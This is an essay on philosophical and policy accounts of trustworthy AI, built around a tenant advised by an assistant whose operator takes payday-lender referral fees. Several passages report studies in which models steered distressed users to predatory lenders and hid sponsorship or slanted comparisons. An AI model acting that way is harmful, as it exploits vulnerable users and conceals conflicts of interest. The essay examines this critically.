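# What Trustworthy AI Requires: Reliability, Self-Knowledge, Care for Vulnerable Users and Disclosure of Commercial Interests

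## What does it mean to call an AI system trustworthy?

Governments, companies and philosophers use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence that people would be right to trust. They agree that AI should be trustworthy but disagree about what this requires. Some of their demands are epistemic, meaning that they concern accuracy, evidence and knowledge of one's own limits. A system should be reliable, and it should notice and report when it may be wrong. Other demands are moral and concern how a system treats people's interests. Two are especially important for conversational assistants such as ChatGPT: protecting users who are easily harmed, and disclosing the system's goals and who earns money from its answers. Disclosing commercial interests became a practical concern when these products began to carry advertising. OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and *Just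 Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) cites reports that the ads were earning at a rate of about $100 million a year within six weeks.

Suppose a tenant is $400 short on the rent due Friday and asks an AI assistant what to do. The assistant's operator is the company that puts an AI model into a product and gives it instructions the user may not see. A payday lender, which makes small, expensive loans against the borrower's next wages, pays the operator for every customer the assistant sends. The assistant could fail the tenant in at least four ways, and any of them can happen without the others.

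The assistant could get the facts wrong, for instance by quoting a $60 charge on a loan that will cost $160. It could also be right by luck, and more certain than it has reason to be. Suppose it states flatly that the landlord must give fourteen days' notice before going to court. That is true where the tenant lives, but the rule varies by place and the assistant doesn't know where the tenant is. Or it could get every fact right, mark the doubtful ones and disclose the lender's payment, yet still take advantage of a frightened tenant by urging them to sign tonight, or by suggesting a loan of $1,000 when $400 would do. It could also give a kind and careful answer that recommends the cheapest loan in town, but not mention the referral fee. A tenant who takes that loan loses no money, but lacks a fact that bears on how closely to check the advice.

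Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, recommended predatory loans in 71% of trials when the lenders were sponsors. Maier's team repeated the test with a user in financial distress and instructed the models to promote three sponsoring payday lenders. Two older OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and ten models with openly available weights did so in 958 of 1,000. Those figures come from a keyword count, so a reply that warned against payday loans would register as promotion. Maier and colleagues read 30 replies and put the resulting error below 2%, but that sample is too small to support such a precise estimate. Most of the models were also small or old, so the results are poor evidence about any product now on sale. They do show that an assistant with such instructions will readily steer a desperate person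 to a lender.

### Relying and trusting

Relying on something means planning on the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do while having doubts. Trust requires more. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, Carolyn McLeod gives three conditions for it. The person who trusts must be open to betrayal, and must count on the other party to be competent and to be willing to do the thing in question. The betrayal condition comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who distinguished trust from reliance by the reaction that fits when things go wrong. Someone whose alarm clock breaks is disappointed, but someone whose friend promised to wake them for an exam and didn't bother can reasonably feel betrayed.

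Trust makes a person vulnerable because it means letting someone else act unsupervised. Checking reduces the risk, but a person who checks everything is no longer trusting. Philosophers tend to hold this more firmly than management researchers do. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that an influential model by Mayer and colleagues keeps monitoring separate from trust. The tenant can't check much, since someone able to work out annual interest rates, compare local lenders and look up eviction law would hardly have needed to ask. Fear and a Friday deadline make the tenant more vulnerable, though users can be vulnerable in other ways too.

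Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever is trusted, and either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients trusted her because they had no way of knowing she was unqualified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it rests on good evidence and well-grounded when its object really is trustworthy, so the patients' trust may have been justified without being well-grounded. Conversely, prejudice can lead people to disbelieve an honest and competent speaker. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, points out that people trust an AI system more readily when it talks like a human, though the voice is no evidence of whether the system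 deserves that trust.

Trust is also usually trust to do a particular thing, so the question of whether a system is trustworthy is incomplete until someone specifies the task. The tenant could sensibly trust an assistant to do the arithmetic on a loan but not to choose the lender.

### The further factor

Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus what Katherine Hawley calls "some extra factor". On this view, to be trustworthy is to be reliable and to meet whatever further expectation trust involves. A minority holds that there is no extra factor. On these "risk-assessment" views, trusting someone means judging the risk of relying on them to be low, and anything that performs dependably is trustworthy, regardless of its motives. These views apply easily to machines, but they don't explain betrayal, since misjudging a risk is different from being betrayed. Philosophers also disagree about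 whether an AI system could have the extra factor, and the answer depends on what that factor is.

Baier's answer was goodwill. In a passage from her 1986 essay quoted in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025), she distinguishes relying on a person's good will from relying on "their dependable habits" or their fear. This explains well why betrayal hurts, since we find that someone we thought cared about us did not. But goodwill seems unnecessary for trust, because people seem able to trust strangers without presuming it. It also seems insufficient, because a confidence trickster relies on the victim's good nature without trusting the victim. In 1996, Karen Jones tried to repair the theory by adding that we expect a trusted person to be moved by the very thought that we are counting on them. She later gave up on goodwill, reasoning that it demands too much if it means friendly feeling and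 becomes "a meaningless catchall" if it means any decent motive. Her later view keeps only the addition. A trustworthy person treats someone's dependence as a reason to come through for them, whether out of love, duty or conscience. The referral fee in the tenant's case works in the opposite direction, because a tenant who needs money more desperately is a better prospect for the lender.

Russell Hardin bases trustworthiness on self-interest instead. On his "encapsulated interest" account, a trustworthy person takes on the other's interests as part of their own because they want the relationship to last. This suits commerce, where an operator presumably wants to keep its users. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects with the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. His conduct is dependable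 and serves most of their interests, yet the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why they had their jobs. His wish to keep them gives him a motive to respect only the interests whose neglect they would notice. An undisclosed referral fee fits this pattern, because a tenant who never learns of the fee won't leave over it.

Hawley defines trust in terms of commitments rather than motives. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To be trustworthy is to act in line with one's commitments, for whatever reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with a person who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may rely on the leftovers, but the person has made no commitment to provide them, so a day without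 leftovers is not a betrayal. Hawley's account also explains distrust better than accounts based on goodwill do, since we distrust careless people without thinking that they wish us ill.

Two objections to tying trust to commitment have some force. Hawley allows commitments to be unspoken, and an unspoken commitment may be a poor guide to what anyone will do. Andrew Kirton gives the counterexample of a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. The officers were relatively safe on lifeboats while enlisted men struggled in the water, and the veteran trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. The rescuers followed that duty and he felt betrayed, so it seems people can trust others to act against their commitments.

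The theory that being trustworthy means meeting one's commitments applies to AI more easily than rival theories do, because it doesn't require feelings. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) builds on a proposal by Jacovi and colleagues that a trustworthy AI system is one able to fulfil explicit, predefined commitments, which they call contracts. Such a contract could require accuracy about loan terms. It's less clear what an operator commits to by offering the public a helpful assistant, and whether taking money from a lender breaks that commitment. The theory helps least with implicit commitments like this one.

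Philosophers have not agreed on a single account of trust, and some now accept that it takes several forms. Most could accept a loose definition of trust as reliance plus an expectation of something more, such as goodwill or commitment. Failing to meet that expectation can count as betrayal.

### Advisers and their interests

The disagreement over motives matters less in everyday dealings with experts, where nearly everyone asks about both skill and honesty. Durán and Pozzi observe that patients rely on a doctor's training. Patients also expect the doctor to use that training for their good. One definition of trust collected in *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) divides it into ability, integrity and benevolence. People outside the academic debate describe trust in similar terms. A respondent quoted in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), which gathered ideas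 of trust from Africans, wanted "capability, goodwill and fortitude to follow through on expectations".

An adviser's knowledge and honesty both matter because the client has to assume that the adviser knows which option is best and will recommend it. Expert advice is valuable because the client couldn't have produced it, and for the same reason the client can't easily tell when it is slanted. Skill doesn't make up for dishonesty and may make things worse, because a skilled adviser can lead a client to a bad purchase using only true statements. In flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues, models rarely lied about the facts of a flight, but some described the sponsored flight in glowing terms or left out its price when the comparison would have been unflattering. Models also often failed to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored, at rates of 89% for GPT-5.1 and 98% for Anthropic's Claude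 4.5 Opus.

An adviser has a conflict of interest when the adviser, or the adviser's owner, gains from advice that may not serve the person advised. This affects the second assumption, not the first. The lender that pays for referrals might also be the cheapest, so a conflict doesn't show that the advice is bad. But the client can no longer assume that the recommended option is the best one, and needs something else to rely on, such as a price comparison, a second opinion or a rule that binds the adviser. A client who doesn't know about the payment has no reason to look for any of these, and knowing may not be enough either. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which an investment chatbot swayed people just as much when they learned that a bank with an interest in the choice had provided it.

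A chatbot earns nothing from the referral, but its operator earns the fee and writes its instructions, and the tenant sees neither. Wu and colleagues list seven situations in which the operator's and user's interests can conflict, including hiding a product's flaw, interrupting a purchase to promote a sponsored rival, and recommending a service that would harm the user. They derive the list partly from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of cooperative conversation, because people who talk to an assistant naturally assume it is cooperating with them.

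### A policy term

"Trustworthy AI" also became an official term in European Union policy. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it to write ethics guidelines. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Governments and private bodies were already publishing lists of principles, and the Commission wanted one framework for a single European market. The group's 52 experts hoped to turn abstract principles into steps that developers could carry out, so that adherence to the voluntary guidelines would not become "an empty PR-exercise". Their draft of December 2018 drew more than 500 comments, many of which contradicted each other. Some critics rejected the label itself. The advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch titled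 its response, written with Swiss researchers, *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*.

The label survived. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements:

- people can make informed choices about the system and oversee what it does
- robustness against errors and attacks
- protection of privacy and careful handling of data
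- transparency
- fair treatment of different groups of people
- benefits for society and the environment
- accountability for the system and its results

This list covers much of what the tenant needs. Accuracy and reliability come under robustness. Transparency includes informing people of a system's capabilities and limitations, telling them that they are dealing with an AI, and making "AI business models" transparent. Protection for someone in temporary distress is harder to find. The European Commission summary of the requirements mentions vulnerable groups only in connection with unfair bias, and a tenant who panics about Friday's rent may not belong to any such group.

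Reinhardt examined roughly 100 sets of AI guidelines from companies, governments and research bodies, and no single principle appeared in all of them as what makes AI trustworthy. Transparency came up often, as did safety, privacy, fairness, accountability, human rights and even economic growth. The sample leans towards documents in English and stops in 2022, but later work gives little sign that the meaning has become clearer. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) finds it still unclear what trusting AI means beyond relying on it. Reinhardt complains that "trustworthy" has become an umbrella term for everything good. Most of the guidelines also treat trust as a means of getting people to adopt AI, and many confuse being trusted with deserving trust. They rarely mention who finances a system as a factor in trust, which is odd given how often they address customers.

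For anyone who has to build or judge a system, the most serious fault Reinhardt found is that the guidelines combine principles that can conflict and don't say which prevails. Transparency and privacy, for example, conflict when they concern the same person or thing. Developers can then pick whichever principle suits them, and users can't tell which one they picked. The European guidelines do, however, list trade-offs as a matter for accountability. Reinhardt mentions several possible solutions without choosing among them: a much shorter list, a strict order of priority, or giving up the notion of trustworthiness for AI. Reinhardt also suggests that societies may need trust in AI less than they need institutions built on distrust, such as binding standards and compulsory audits.

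Full disclosure and avoiding harm can easily conflict in the tenant's case. To disclose everything, the assistant would have to tell a frightened person that it is a machine, that it may be wrong about local law, and that its operator has a contract with the lender it is about to name. Avoiding harm might call for two sentences and the telephone number of a rent-relief office. Both demands are listed under trustworthiness, without a ranking.

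## Is reliability enough, or must trustworthy AI also be moral?

If trust requires something more than reliance, a machine may lack it, and philosophers disagree about whether AI can then be called trustworthy. Some conclude that it shouldn't be, and that developers should aim for reliability instead. Others define trustworthiness so that a machine can have it, for example by doing the job it exists to do or by following the norms of its role. The choice matters to the tenant because an assistant could be reliable about every detail of a payday loan and still work for the lender.

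### The argument from missing motives

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reject that verdict but set out the reasoning behind it:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps to moral obligations, towards the person who trusts it.
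2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

If the argument works, the words "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy" don't apply to machines, just as colour words don't apply to numbers. So it doesn't make AI untrustworthy in the way that a swindler is.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) considers three families of theories of trust. AI can satisfy those based on risk assessment, but Ryan argues that these describe only reliance, because people sometimes trust others despite their record, as when former enemies sign a peace treaty. Theories based on goodwill exclude AI because it doesn't care about anyone. Theories based on what the trusted party ought to do exclude it because nobody can hold it responsible.

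Ryan supports this with a case from the philosopher Tavani, who imagines riding in a driverless car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, but the robot won't drive through a red light. Tavani would feel let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its software allowed it no other action.

Joshua Hatherley applies the argument to medicine in *Limits of trust in medical AI*. When a chronically ill man sees his doctor of 15 years about a new pain, he counts on her motives, and he could blame her if she neglected him. If an AI system made a fatal misdiagnosis, people would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley worries that doctors would have to defer to AI that outperformed them, so the most important judgements in a patient's care would come from something the patient can rely on but not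 trust. A doctor's power over a sick person creates a fiduciary duty to use that power for the patient's good, and a machine can take over the doctor's judgement without taking on that duty.

The claim that trust requires motives is open to challenge, since Katherine Hawley's theory requires only commitments. The claim about AI is also dated, because Ryan discusses only "narrow" systems built for limited tasks and pictures their responses as programmed in advance. A general-purpose assistant's behaviour comes instead from training on vast amounts of text. Still, its wider range of abilities doesn't show that it cares about anyone. The point about responsibility holds up well whatever the truth about motives, since a tenant who takes a ruinous loan on an assistant's advice can't get compensation from the model.

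Responsibility is also Ryan's main practical concern. If the public comes to place its trust in AI itself, a manufacturer can blame the car for a crash. On the auction site eBay, Ryan says, users rely on the software but trust the company to deal with fraud. So under this argument, the moral demands on an AI service still apply, but to the people who build and run it.

### Is moral trust unnecessary?

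Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines* that it is wrong to promote moral trust in AI and that we don't need such trust.

On their definition, to trust someone is to expect them to do the right thing for the right reasons. A trustworthy data scientist, for example, collects a representative sample because an unrepresentative one would be biased. They draw on the philosopher Allan Gibbard, and say that an agent follows a moral norm only if it feels the norm's pull or understands it as a norm. A child who decides not to steal because stealing is wrong follows a norm, while Jupiter merely conforms to the laws of physics. They consider AI more like Jupiter, so they think calling it trustworthy misleads people and encourages them to see it as a person. They suggest that policy writers say "reliable" wherever it could replace "trustworthy" without loss of meaning.

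This is convincing for a program that produces risk scores, but less so for a language model. Gibbard ties the understanding of norms to language, and language models can state a norm and argue about whether it applies to a case. That may fall short of understanding, but Dorsch and Deroy don't argue enough to show that it does. They argue separately against machine emotion, on the grounds that emotion depends on a body that has to regulate itself to survive.

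Their claim that moral trust is unnecessary doesn't depend on any of this. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People who use an AI system to make decisions are vulnerable because it may be wrong without their noticing.
2. What protects them is calibration, which means relying on the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.
3. Information about the system's reliability improves calibration, and moral motives in the system would not.
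4. So a system that communicates its reliability doesn't also need to be morally trustworthy.

Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores phoned-in allegations of child mistreatment. The score predicts how likely the family is to have long-term involvement with child welfare services. Above a threshold an investigation is compulsory, and below it a human screener decides. If a morally perfect person produced the scores instead, the screener still wouldn't know which ones to believe, because a good person doesn't necessarily know what predicts abuse. Learning that the scorer had acted from fear rather than sadness wouldn't help much either. It would help to know whether the tool was 80% or only 20% confident in a score of 18 out of 20, and which facts had raised the score.

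Dorsch and Deroy do think moral trust is useful in other cases. You might let your partner cut your hair although they have never cut anyone's, because you know they will be careful, and their character makes up for the missing track record. They think a machine-learning system need never lack a track record, provided that its training data has a ground truth, meaning a set of correct answers against which developers can check the system. They restrict their claim to such systems, and add that using a system for new tasks without the right training would be unethical and bad engineering.

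Chatbots, however, constantly face new tasks. Some of the tenant's questions have a correct answer, such as the annual interest rate on a loan, but "What should I do?" has no standard answer to check a reply against. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* (2024) describes chatbots as multifunctional tools that translate, summarise and answer questions, among other things, and a good record at one task is limited evidence about another. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources of information and argues that chatbots present a new kind of challenge. A user who can't establish how reliable a chatbot is on the question at hand has the same gap that character fills in the haircut case. That doesn't show that the chatbot has a character to fill it, but Dorsch and Deroy's argument that communicated reliability is enough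 does not apply to chatbots.

Another problem would remain even if every question had an answer key. The screener and the tool's owners presumably both want accurate scores, but the tenant and the lender want different things. An assistant might report, correctly and with 99% confidence, that a loan carries a $60 charge, and leave out a cheaper loan from a lender that pays no referral fee. Calibration would not protect the tenant, because nothing the assistant said was wrong. An honest adviser would mention the other loan, so moral motives would help here. Dorsch and Deroy themselves remark that someone can be a perfectly competent liar, and that a cousin's dependability is no comfort if the cousin is dependably immoral.

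Accuracy can't settle everything, even for the screening tool. A confidence figure measures how well a system predicts its target, but not whether the target was a good one. Somebody chose to have the tool predict the future involvement of welfare services, which is not the same as harm to a child. Repeated allegations also raise the score, including those that separated parents make against each other during custody disputes.

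### Trustworthiness as doing one's job

If reliability is too little and a conscience is too much to ask, trustworthiness might consist in something between the two. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, look for it in a system's function. They complain that official lists of requirements never explain why a property belongs on the list, and they offer a theory meant to supply the reason:

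1. To be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations.
2. Things that have functions have obligations that come from those functions.
3. AI systems have functions.
4. So an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations its functions give it.

"Obligation" here means only what something should do to function properly. A heart should pump blood, and one that beats too slowly to do so is malfunctioning, but it isn't morally at fault.

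An artefact can have two kinds of function. Its design function is what its designer intended it to do. Its acquired function, which Simion and Kelp call "etiological", is something beneficial that earlier artefacts of its kind did and that helps to explain why such artefacts still exist. A knife normally has both, since its maker meant it to cut and people keep making knives because they cut. But the two can conflict. Suppose someone designs a cancer-diagnosis system to crash whenever it encounters a common type of tumour. When it crashes, it fulfils its design function but fails at its acquired function, which is to find tumours. Simion and Kelp hold that the acquired function overrides the design function, so the system is untrustworthy.

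On this theory, trustworthiness comes in degrees. A system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its function-based obligations to perform that task, and more trustworthy the closer it comes to this maximum. Calling a system trustworthy without naming a task means that it comes close enough to the maximum on the tasks that matter in the conversation, which may differ between a hospital's patients and its managers. The theory also explains why requirements vary between systems. A credit-scoring system should be explainable because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their score. A diagnostic system may not need to explain itself to patients, who would understand little of a complicated explanation.

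Kelp and Simion (2024) argue in *Trustworthy AI*, a later reply to critics, that a theory of trust must allow for trustworthy machines. They note that people say they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck, and argue that anyone who denies this is trust must explain why so many people are mistaken. This usage is weak evidence because, as Zanotti and colleagues point out, people use "trust" and "rely on" almost interchangeably in everyday speech. Kelp and Simion have a better argument against the view that trust requires the possibility of betrayal. The official motto of the United States is "In God we trust", and people who mean it don't think that a perfect being might betray them.

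Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, challenges the claim that having a function creates an obligation. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being with a mind devoted to navigating vehicles. Her skill keeps her alive, so navigation is both what her maker intended and what explains her survival, yet she has no obligation to navigate. Kelp and Simion reply that a function implies only that a thing should do its job when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs has breached no obligation. That qualifies the claim but doesn't answer the objection, since the navigator could be in perfect health and sitting in a car. I think the better answer is that she "should" navigate only in a functional sense, not a moral one. But if a machine's obligations are also merely functional, it is doubtful whether they are enough to justify trust.

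Choi also argues that doing more than one's duty should count towards trustworthiness. A device that guides drivers well without any obligation to do so seems at least as trustworthy as one that has the obligation. Kelp and Simion answer that doing more than one's duty doesn't always count, since a nursery that hands out stickers on Fridays is no more trustworthy than an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

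### An assistant built to sell

The most damaging objection concerns functions that work against the user. In *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, Carter (2023) gives the example of YouTube's video recommender, whose function is to keep people watching and so earn advertising revenue. Researchers have linked it to the spread of conspiracy theories. If every function creates obligations, the recommender could be maximally trustworthy. If only the function of representing things accurately does, the recommender rightly doesn't count as trustworthy, but neither does a good coding system, because its function is to produce useful programs rather than true descriptions. Carter put early ChatGPT in the same group, arguing that OpenAI had optimised it for fluent conversation over accuracy.

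The philosopher Rune Nyrup objects that if trustworthiness means reliably fulfilling a function, then a system that reliably fulfills a function opposed to its users' interests counts as trustworthy, even though those users have good reason not to trust it.

An operator might build an assistant to send borrowers to a payday lender. Its design function would be to make referrals. If operators keep such assistants running because referrals pay, that is also its acquired function. The rule applied to the sabotaged cancer system doesn't help here, because the two functions are the same. If reliability were enough, an assistant that persuades 95 of every 100 worried tenants to apply for a loan would be more trustworthy than one that persuades 60.

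Simion and Kelp could point out that an acquired function requires a benefit, and that costly debt doesn't benefit the tenant. But it does benefit the lender and the operator, and the theory doesn't specify who must benefit. This hardly matters for knives, since makers profit by selling knives that cut. The assistants now on sale are less clear cases than my example. People keep using them because the answers are useful, and operators keep running them partly for the money, so both facts may help explain why they exist.

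Kelp and Simion, by contrast, argue that moral norms bear on whether and how we should use a system, or whether we should modify it, but not on how trustworthy it is. They distinguish being trustworthy at a task, being a trustworthy thing of some kind, and simply being trustworthy. YouTube's recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching. It isn't trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories or at doing what is morally right, because it has no such functions. As for kinds, a gang member who swiftly carries out a killing the boss ordered is to that extent a trustworthy gang member, however horrible the act.

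The reply is consistent, but it makes the word "trustworthy" much less useful to the public. Tenants trust an assistant to advise them, not to make referrals. Kelp and Simion can say that the selling assistant isn't trustworthy as an adviser, but not that it has failed in any obligation, since it never had the function of advising. The assistant's obligations then depend on its function, and an operator can build a sales tool and present it to the public as an adviser.

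Nyrup's own proposal deals with this better. He keeps the idea that trustworthiness means meeting obligations, but derives an AI system's obligations from the social practice it takes part in. A system that fills a human-like role, such as diagnosing illness or giving financial advice, takes on obligations from the norms that should govern that role. Those norms may change when a machine joins the practice. A diagnostic system need not explain its findings to patients if a doctor who understands the case can do so. By the same reasoning, an assistant that advises a tenant directly has more obligations, because no human adviser is there to ask about other debts or mention the referral fee.

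Kelp and Simion object that machines took over human roles in factories long ago, yet it would be odd to hold those machines to moral norms. I don't find this persuasive for advisers, because attending to the client's interests is part of giving advice, whereas a machine that replaces an assembly-line worker takes over few duties of that kind. Their other objection, that some practices serve bad ends, is stronger. Nyrup admits this, and payday lending is an established practice with its own norms. Nyrup suggests counting something as a social practice only if it benefits everyone or lets people hold each other accountable. But then a harmful recommender might not belong to a social practice, in which case no norms would apply to it. To criticise a practice, Nyrup needs moral standards that don't come from the practice itself.

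Fei Song offers a compromise in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023). Song keeps goodwill as the test of trustworthiness and accepts that present AI can only be reliable. People can trust the network around the AI, however, if the technology is reliable and the people involved are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion answer that a network can treat a group unjustly even when nothing is wrong with any part of it, as happens with systemic racism. Advertising could produce the same result. An accurate model, a well-meaning engineer and a law-abiding lender might together create a service that sends the poorest users to the most expensive credit.

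### Keeping the word or asking for credibility

Zanotti and colleagues argue that the term "trustworthy AI" is valuable because it covers both reliability and ethics, and that speaking only of "reliable AI", as Ryan recommends, would lose the ethical part. In the European guidelines, accuracy and robustness fall under just one of the seven requirements. The requirements put into practice four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which includes openness about a system's capabilities and purpose.

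They therefore treat trust in AI and trust between people as two notions with a common core. Both start from reliability but require more, and both give a vulnerable person some assurance in a risky situation. If a colleague holds a rickety ladder while you climb it, their moral obligation not to let you fall gives you assurance beyond their past record with ladders. With an AI system, fairness, transparency and human oversight provide the assurance that goodwill provides between people. A machine can have these features, or its operators can provide them, even if the machine has no motives. The "conceptual nonsense" argument fails because it depends on the assumption that all trust must resemble trust between people.

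Their main example doesn't quite prove their point. Some systems for detecting skin cancer do very well in tests but perform significantly worse on dark skin. That is unfair, but it also means the systems are unreliable for some patients, which a developer could reveal by reporting accuracy for each group. The tenant's assistant is a better example, because everything it says can be accurate even when a fee is undisclosed.

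Using one word for two notions can also mislead people. A tenant who hears that an assistant is trustworthy may take the word in its everyday sense and think someone is looking out for them. Zanotti and colleagues consider the worry that talk of trust takes responsibility away from humans, and the suggestion that we should instead stretch "reliance" to cover ethics. They reply that building ethics into reliance could also relieve people of responsibility, by turning moral questions into technical ones for designers. This shows at most that the rival proposal has the same weakness as theirs.

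Löschke (2025), in *Credible LLMs*, a set of lecture slides, proposes a narrower test for language models that act as advisers. Advice is meant to give someone reasons, so asking only whether a model behaves as expected misses part of what advisers do. Löschke asks whether the model is credible. A credible human expert knows the subject and is truthful, which means being guided by the truth rather than by goodwill towards the client. Since truthfulness in this sense is hard to attribute to a model, Löschke replaces it with three criteria for how the model gives advice:

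- It must not nudge the user towards a particular course of action.
- It must not tell users what they want to hear.
- It must not fake expertise, so it has to mark the fields it is competent in and point out gaps in reliable information.

Löschke thinks users should weigh a model's advice alongside their other evidence and not let it replace their own reasons, because otherwise humans would lose meaningful control.

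Developers could test for these criteria far more easily than for goodwill, but the ban on nudging can't be absolute, because a list of lenders has to put one of them first. The criteria also leave out commercial interests. An assistant could meet all three while giving a balanced and accurate comparison of four lenders, all of which pay for referrals, and never mentioning credit unions or the payments. Löschke proposes in the talk's abstract to judge models by credibility "rather than" trustworthiness but calls for both in the slides, and the example suggests that the slides are right.

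### What the theories imply for vulnerable users and disclosure

Reliability may be enough when a system's answers can be checked and nobody behind it gains from steering the user. An assistant that earns referral fees must also meet moral requirements, but we can apply these to its conduct and its operator without first deciding whether a machine can have a conscience. The theories differ on how much the tenant is owed and by whom.

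For Ryan and Hatherley, the operator has to protect the tenant because the model can't have duties to anyone. Hatherley's account of medicine suggests that the operator's duty should be more demanding when the user is desperate, since it comes from one side's vulnerability and the other's power. The tenant also has a strong claim to disclosure, because if only the operator could deserve trust, users need to know who the operator is and how it makes its money.

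Dorsch and Deroy would protect people by telling them when the system is likely to be wrong. That works better for a screener who handles scores every day than for a frightened person who has never borrowed from a payday lender. Their view also gives a reason against making the system sound sympathetic, since that could encourage moral trust in a machine, even though a panicking tenant may take in advice more easily when it sounds kind. They discuss disclosing reliability, not commercial interests, but their reasoning also applies to referral fees, because a fee affects how far people should rely on the advice.

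On Simion and Kelp's theory, both requirements depend on the assistant's function. If its function is to advise, it may be obliged to reveal the fee because people need that information, just as they need a credit-scoring system to explain a refusal. If its function is to sell, it may do that better by keeping quiet, and any objection has to be a moral criticism of the operator. Nyrup's theory gives the tenant more protection, because an assistant in an adviser's role would have to follow the norms that should govern advisers. Those plausibly include declaring a conflict of interest and not exploiting a client's panic.

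Zanotti and colleagues can include both requirements directly, under the prevention of harm and openness about a system's purpose. They don't rank the two, so their theory doesn't determine which takes priority when full disclosure would distress or confuse the user. Löschke's criteria protect the tenant from pressure and flattery but require little else. Löschke distinguishes a trustworthy adviser, who considers everything relevant to the client's good, from a credible one, who supplies expertise in a particular field. If the tenant asks which payday loan is cheapest, a credible assistant could just name the loan, while a trustworthy one would also mention the rent-relief office.

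## How can users tell whether an AI system is reliable?

Every account of trustworthy AI discussed so far includes reliability, so people need a way to tell whether a system is reliable. A run of right answers isn't enough. The philosopher Alvin Goldman wrote in 1976 that a way of forming beliefs is reliable if it produces true beliefs in actual situations and would also do so in relevant counterfactual situations, which could have arisen but didn't. Dorsch and Deroy extend this to anything that performs a task. A clock that stopped at noon is right if someone looks at it at noon, but it would have been wrong at one o'clock. An assistant that correctly quotes a $60 charge on the tenant's $400 loan is reliable at this only if it would also have been right about a $500 loan, or about the same loan when the tenant worded the question badly.

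Users sometimes notice that a system is unreliable. Dorsch and Deroy mention child-welfare screeners who thought their scoring tool unreliable because its score seemed to change at random when they reran it on the same information. But rerunning a system won't reveal an error it makes every time, and nobody can observe what it would have done in cases that never arose. Users therefore need indirect evidence, which could come from the system's inner workings or from how people built and tested it.

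### Looking inside or checking from outside

Advocates of transparency hold that people are justified in believing an output when they can see how the system produced it. Durán and Pozzi describe a system that classed a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fall into that class, so one might suspect that the system had relied on his country of origin. A program that measures the influence of each input showed that his marital status, family relationship and education had influenced the result most.

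The main objection is that this explanation comes from another program, which may be faulty or slanted towards the interests of a bank. Checking it with a third program raises the same doubts about that program. Even an explanation that accurately describes how a system reached its answer may not justify believing the answer. Knowing that a system classified a mole as cancerous because the mole is asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm doesn't establish that the diagnosis is right.

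Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer an alternative called computational reliabilism, which they first developed for computer simulations. It builds on Goldman's view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A simulation may run through far more steps than anyone could inspect, but researchers can still be justified in believing its results if it usually gets them right. Durán and Formanek look for four kinds of evidence that it does:

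- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the real world closely enough for the intended use
- robustness, meaning that differently built models agree, as when researchers compare two simulations of an epidemic in Italy
- a track record, including failures
- expert knowledge, which is weak evidence by itself because one expert's opinion may be idiosyncratic

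Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the approach to machine learning and argues that high accuracy alone doesn't justify believing a system's output. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to tell criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 ID photographs. It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the network had originally found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that even a high score doesn't justify calling a person a criminal because of their face. Without a sound theory linking facial features, such as the curve of a mouth, to crime, there is little reason to expect the same success with other photographs.

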